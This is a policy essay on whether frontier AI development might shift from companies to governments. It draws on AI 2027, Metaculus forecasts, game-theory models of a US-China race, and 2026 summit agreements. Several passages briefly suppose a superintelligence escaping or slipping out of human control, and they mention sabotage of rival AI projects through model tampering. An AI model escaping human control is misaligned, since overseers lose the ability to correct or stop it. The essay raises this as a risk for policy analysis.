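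On this view, an AI model is more like electricity than a bomb. It becomes a weapon only when combined with military data, software and equipment, which armed forces already know how to guard. A government could therefore buy models from several companies and keep its own uses secret.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A spy can steal a finished model by copying a file and get most of what its developer spent billions to create, which isn't possible with a country's electricity industry. A general-purpose model can also be dangerous before any army adapts it. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic's testers attributed Mythos's hacking ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, so it emerged without special training.

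But a national project might not keep such abilities secret for long. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, and officials may not act until several developers already have the abilities they want to keep secret. So far, the US government has mostly done what the critics would expect and signed contracts with several companies. The main exception is the June order, in which officials restricted the models themselves.

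### Government control in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario about a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They say their uncertainty increases substantially beyond 2026, so the later dates are best read as one possible path.

| In the scenario | Events up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
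| Mid-2026: China begins nationalising AI research and pooling its developers' work | Chinese developers still compete, and most of their outside funding isn't from the state |
| Late 2026: The Pentagon starts contracting directly with OpenBrain | The Pentagon signed contracts with four developers in mid-2025 |
| February 2027: China steals OpenBrain's best model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team | No known equivalent |
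| August 2027: The White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to give other companies' data centres to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger | Pentagon officials reportedly threatened Anthropic with the Act over its limits on military use |
| October 2027: Government officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain | No known equivalent |

The president also considers nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, but his advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The government gains control anyway by adding conditions to the Pentagon contract, though OpenBrain never has to ask for money. The government acts because of the theft, fear that the AI will escape human control, and distrust of a company that has become so powerful.

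In AI 2027, China's motive is closer to the argument that rising costs push AI companies to seek state backing, because the fictional Chinese company DeepCent can't keep up without government help. But DeepCent is short of chips, which American export controls make hard to buy, so the state helps mainly by directing the country's chips to one project.

FutureSearch, whose staff had contributed a more cautious forecast of AI progress to *AI 2027*, found an "unnerving number of parallels" when it checked the scenario in April 2026. It also noted that China had done little of what the scenario describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits the scenario with predicting something like the fight over Fable. He is judging a scenario he helped write, and the resemblance is loose. In the scenario, OpenBrain and the government grow steadily closer, whereas Washington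 blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic had refused, is more like OpenBrain.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the government lets OpenBrain keep racing. In the other, it combines the leading American projects to give OpenBrain more resources and bring in outside safety researchers. To do this, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The critic SE Gyges, quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, reads this as a version of OpenAI's business plan, because the government would liquidate OpenAI's competitors for it. Those competitors would have strong reasons to fight the plan in court and in Congress.

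Kokotajlo's team has since written a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the government follows the team's advice. He told Lawfare that the sequel is a recommendation, so it shouldn't count as evidence that he expects such a policy.

### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' predictions, give much lower odds of a government project. In late October 2026, they saw an 11% chance that the first AGI would come from a government project and an 87% chance that it would come from a for-profit company. The government figure has hardly changed since 2024, when it was 10%. Either the year's events didn't change many minds, or few people returned to update a forecast that may not be settled for decades.

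The Metaculus figure is no higher than the workshop's 34%, even though it covers governments everywhere, including China's. This may be because the Metaculus question is about AGI, while the workshop's was about faster AI research, and different people answered.

Small differences between Metaculus figures don't mean much. In July 2025, forecasters gave government a 15% chance in *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), but the probabilities for all six types of group added up to 106%. In 2024, forecasters thought a nationalised organisation was slightly more likely to build the first AGI than a government project, at 12%, although most people would count a nationalised organisation as a kind of government project.

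Another question, which a user posted in 2020, is when a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI will begin, if ever. In October 2025, the median forecast was November 2027. By October 2026, it was February 2028. The range of likely dates then started in July 2026, which had already passed, so some forecasts were probably out of date.

Metaculus forecasters expect the first general AI system in November 2030, well after the median start of a national project. They must therefore think such a project could easily lose to a company. For illustration, suppose there is a 70% chance that a project starts before AGI exists, and that a government can be first only through such a project:

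chance that the project gets there first = 11% ÷ 70% ≈ 16%

A national project would no longer have an obvious funding advantage over private companies, which is one reason to doubt that it will happen. The New Atlantis points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks would each cost about $100 billion a year today, roughly what investors had committed to Stargate. Epoch AI has estimated that a US national project could assemble the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, drawing 7.4 gigawatts. At $38 billion a gigawatt, that would cost about $280 billion, a little over a third of what the hyperscalers are investing this year.

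A government could gain more computing power by combining the data centres that companies already own. In the scenario *AI 2027*, giving the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain, the fictional leading developer, would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. This would require legal power and political will, but much less public money than building the same capacity.

### Forecasts about money and forecasts about security

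Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predict that governments will act mainly for security reasons. Metaculus reports probabilities without a shared explanation for them. Parker and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, come closest to the argument about rising costs. Their 2025 framework sorts plausible futures for AI training by who pays for it, to help governments and companies decide when each kind of funding makes sense.

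The supporters of government coordination whom Parker and colleagues describe hope for enormous gains in productivity and well-being, along with the advantages of being first. A state might pay for AI development for these reasons even while private investors were still willing to fund a slower effort.

The workshop's 34% covers government-led projects with any motive, so it doesn't estimate how likely rising costs are to bring in the state. If cost were the deciding reason in a quarter of those projects (an invented share), the chance of a cost-driven project would be 8.5%. The 34% also includes 14 percentage points for the consortium, which might need little public money.

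The other 66% includes futures in which private funding isn't enough and the government guarantees a developer's loans or pays for its data centres, but leaves decisions about training to the company. It also includes futures in which a government project finishes second, or a government takes over a model after a company has built it.

The workshop had no question on how likely a leading developer is to fail to raise the private money it needs, or on how likely the government is to pay if that happens. Asking forecasters both questions would test the cost argument directly.

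## If governments paid, would the race become one between states?

Even if a frontier developer ran out of private money and a government paid its bills, the race might stay commercial, as it did for Rolls-Royce under state ownership. For public money to produce a race between states, three more things have to be true:

1. A government that pays for frontier AI also controls its development.
2. A government in control cares most about beating rival states.
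3. Rival states respond by paying for projects of their own.

### Paying without directing

Governments can already support AI companies as customers, landlords or passive shareholders without deciding what a developer trains.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to separate payment from control. It would leave AGI to companies whose shares almost anyone can buy, including governments that are rivals of the host country. Ordinary shares might carry one vote each, and founders' shares 1,000. Suppose a foreign wealth fund bought 20% of a company in ordinary shares, the founders held 2% in high-vote shares, and other investors held the rest in ordinary shares. The fund would get a fifth of the profits but only about 1% of the votes.

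Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership in which American allies and companies would share the cost of frontier training with the US government. Allies could object or withdraw, but the US government would probably make the decisions. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which partner countries join at one of three levels according to how much they pay. A country's level affects the technology it receives, the contracts its companies can bid for and how soon it gets the aircraft.

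A government can also control a developer without paying for it. Under Bostrom's plan, the host country could stop a company from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards, even if the state owned no shares in it. Paying is most likely to bring control when a developer has no other source of funding, because the government can then set the conditions.

### Whom a government wants to beat

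A state that controlled a developer might use it to raise revenue, protect jobs or make AI safer. The American proposals for public stakes were mainly about sharing the gains with citizens, and India subsidises AI to make it useful at home.

Rivalry between states becomes the main concern if officials believe that the first country with superintelligence could dominate all the others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that such dominance would require two conditions. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere in time. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can resist domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political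 scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could get past a nuclear power's countermeasures.

A government that expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, would have less reason to care who trained the best model first. It would probably care more about how well its own companies and armed forces used AI.

American leaders already talk as if they are in a race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Private investors and customers are still paying for frontier training, so the rivalry came before the public money, as it did with the atomic bomb. If Washington started paying, it would probably aim the work at beating China, but a shortage of private money wouldn't have caused the rivalry.

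The evidence about China is weaker. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American national project that officials intended to win a race with China could start that race.

### How a rival might respond

China might answer an American project with one of its own. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators generally agree that more American restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. This is weak evidence because commentators who want Washington to drop its restrictions have a reason to call them useless.

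China would also struggle to match an American project while it is short of advanced chips. Belfield lists three options for a country that can't win: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten coercion, from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes. Such a country could also try to steal the leader's models, which would cost far less than training its own.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China should both prefer an agreement, because even the winner of a race might suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. The table applies their illustrative scores to the two countries, with higher scores being better.

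| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **The US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Suppose American officials think there is a probability p that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when:

10p > 1 + p, which means p > 1/9

With these scores, the United States should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that China will also hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries could cooperate even with only imperfect ways to check on each other.

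The result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If officials thought being the only country with superintelligence was worth 8, restraint would be the better choice only if the chance of Chinese restraint were above 33%. If they valued it above 10, racing would be better whatever China did. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous it would be to win.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could reasonably decide to race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

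Any such agreement would need inspections or other checks, and these may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. The largest AI data centres now belong to companies, and developers use many of the same chips to serve customers and to do research, so an inspector could count the chips without learning what they were being used for. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres, but they accept that checking would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

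### Four possible outcomes

What happens after governments start paying depends on how they use their influence and on how their rivals respond.

| Outcome | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Companies keep racing, with state help | Developers still have other sources of money, and officials can get the models they need through contracts |
| National projects race each other | Officials in both countries expect a decisive advantage, think they can win, and don't trust the other side to hold back |
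| An allied project has no close rival | Allies accept American leadership, and rivals can neither get enough chips nor steal the models |
| A state slows development | Officials fear AI or a war more than falling behind, and rivals either slow down too or are far behind |

### Companies racing with state help

Rising costs wouldn't necessarily leave only one project for a government to take over. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that there is room for a second developer if total revenue is more than double the cost of one project. The government could work with both through contracts and partnerships.

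Forethought thinks competition could improve or worsen safety. Companies might neglect safety work to release models sooner, but they might also examine each other's systems, publish safety research and try to sell safer products. Regulation could limit the damage. Belfield is more pessimistic because companies have limited cash, face pressure from shareholders and don't bear all the consequences of the risks they create. Public money could ease the cash shortage, but the companies would still be competing.

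Bostrom favours private development partly because laws protecting property are well established. Investors around the world would have a personal interest in opposing nationalisation, and rival countries could share in the profits instead of competing whatever the consequences. Frontier AI already resembles his model in some ways, since Gulf state funds own shares in several developers and Anthropic is now publicly traded.

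He admits that rivals would keep their own projects, because the United States might refuse to sell them its best AI. He hopes only that owning shares would make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent. Even this may be optimistic, because the June order showed that American officials can cut off foreign users within days, and a share of the profits wouldn't restore a country's access. The US government can also block large foreign investments or restrict the investors' voting rights.

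Bostrom suggests ways to protect foreign investors, such as placing data centres in several countries and giving a group of governments joint power to switch them off. But a government that expected AI to determine who wins a war would be very unlikely to give foreign states that power.

### National projects racing each other

Katzke and Futerman call a race between national projects a trap because the belief that justifies it, that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, would also give a rival good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The leading country could avoid this risk in only three cases. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race. The project might stay secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave much time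 for safety.

A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve extremely quickly, leaving researchers little time to develop new ways to control it. Katzke and Futerman expect competition to make this worse by drawing people and money away from research on control. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

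In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that rivals would let a country achieve dominance through a national AI project. A rival could bribe or threaten employees to tamper with a model, hack the training process, attack the cooling and power systems, or even bomb the data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Because any country seeking dominance would have to expect sabotage, the standoff might delay superintelligence.

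Protecting data centres against attack would be expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. A national project might therefore cost more than the commercial one it replaced and still be vulnerable to hackers and spies.

They expect a race to make governments much more willing to take risks. Officials might accept a 10% chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. That is more than 30,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

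The threat of sabotage may not keep the peace, because a country has to know when a rival's project has become dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI as they count missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. A country might strike too late, or attack a data centre that only served ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and clear rules about escalation to prevent such mistakes, so the standoff they describe would also need some cooperation.

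### An allied project with a clear lead

Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot project that ordered the next generation of AI chips in advance. If the pilot went well, the partners would build a larger cluster every year or two. Companies could eventually join because the partnership would get the newest chips first.

Allies would bring money and leverage over chip supplies, since Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies dominate important parts of the supply chain. If the allies kept chip supplies from rivals, the partnership would have a clear lead and could spend longer on safety testing. Any one leader would also find it harder to plan a surprise attack if allies and companies knew about each training run. The partners could share some risk assessments with China to reassure it.

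Belfield ranks an allied project above private and national ones on safety, legitimacy and the chance of keeping the peace, but last on feasibility. After losing access to two American models in June, allies may be less willing to pay for a project in which the US government has the final say.

Forethought agrees that pooling compute could give the United States a bigger lead and more time to slow down later. But China might combine its own projects in response, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to interrupt the supply of chips. American leaders who had pooled compute to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

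Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and accepts that one project could reduce racing if China lacked the compute to respond. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, because China has far less compute but its best models trail by only months. Forethought might also be wrong about security if the government could protect one project from spies but not several.

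Governments could also form a broader collaboration. Forethought explores this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but describes most of the work as part of a line of research it doesn't plan to continue.

### A state that slows development

A government with a say over training could slow frontier AI down. That would be easier than persuading several competing companies to stop, and it would give researchers more time to work on safety. Forethought thinks such work would be especially valuable between the arrival of human-level AI and superintelligence.

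Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could also lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Armed forces want many of the abilities it would ban, such as hacking, and without reliable checks each side would carry on for fear that the other was working in secret. They think countries would need the threat of force to keep a treaty in place. Katzke and Futerman had earlier argued instead that fear of the conflict a race could cause might be enough to sustain a treaty, and that a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology.

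### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed restraint several times in 2026, although neither was known to have a national project to build superintelligence. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They met again at the White House on 24 September, where Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

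The September summit still produced plans for a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term Trump now prefers for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Even so, the channel could be useful if a data centre failed during a crisis and officials suspected sabotage.

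Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

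Little of this has appeared in writing. The White House fact sheet included the September plans, but the military agreement became public when Bessent described it to CNBC. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The talks are modest evidence that state involvement can lead to restraint as well as rivalry. Only governments can make promises about their armed forces, although companies can agree on safety practices among themselves. Neither government had to pay for frontier training to make these promises, so states can negotiate about AI development without funding it. But the rivalry continued during the talks. The United States tightened its export limits on advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit, and the terms announced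 so far don't restrict what either country's developers may train.
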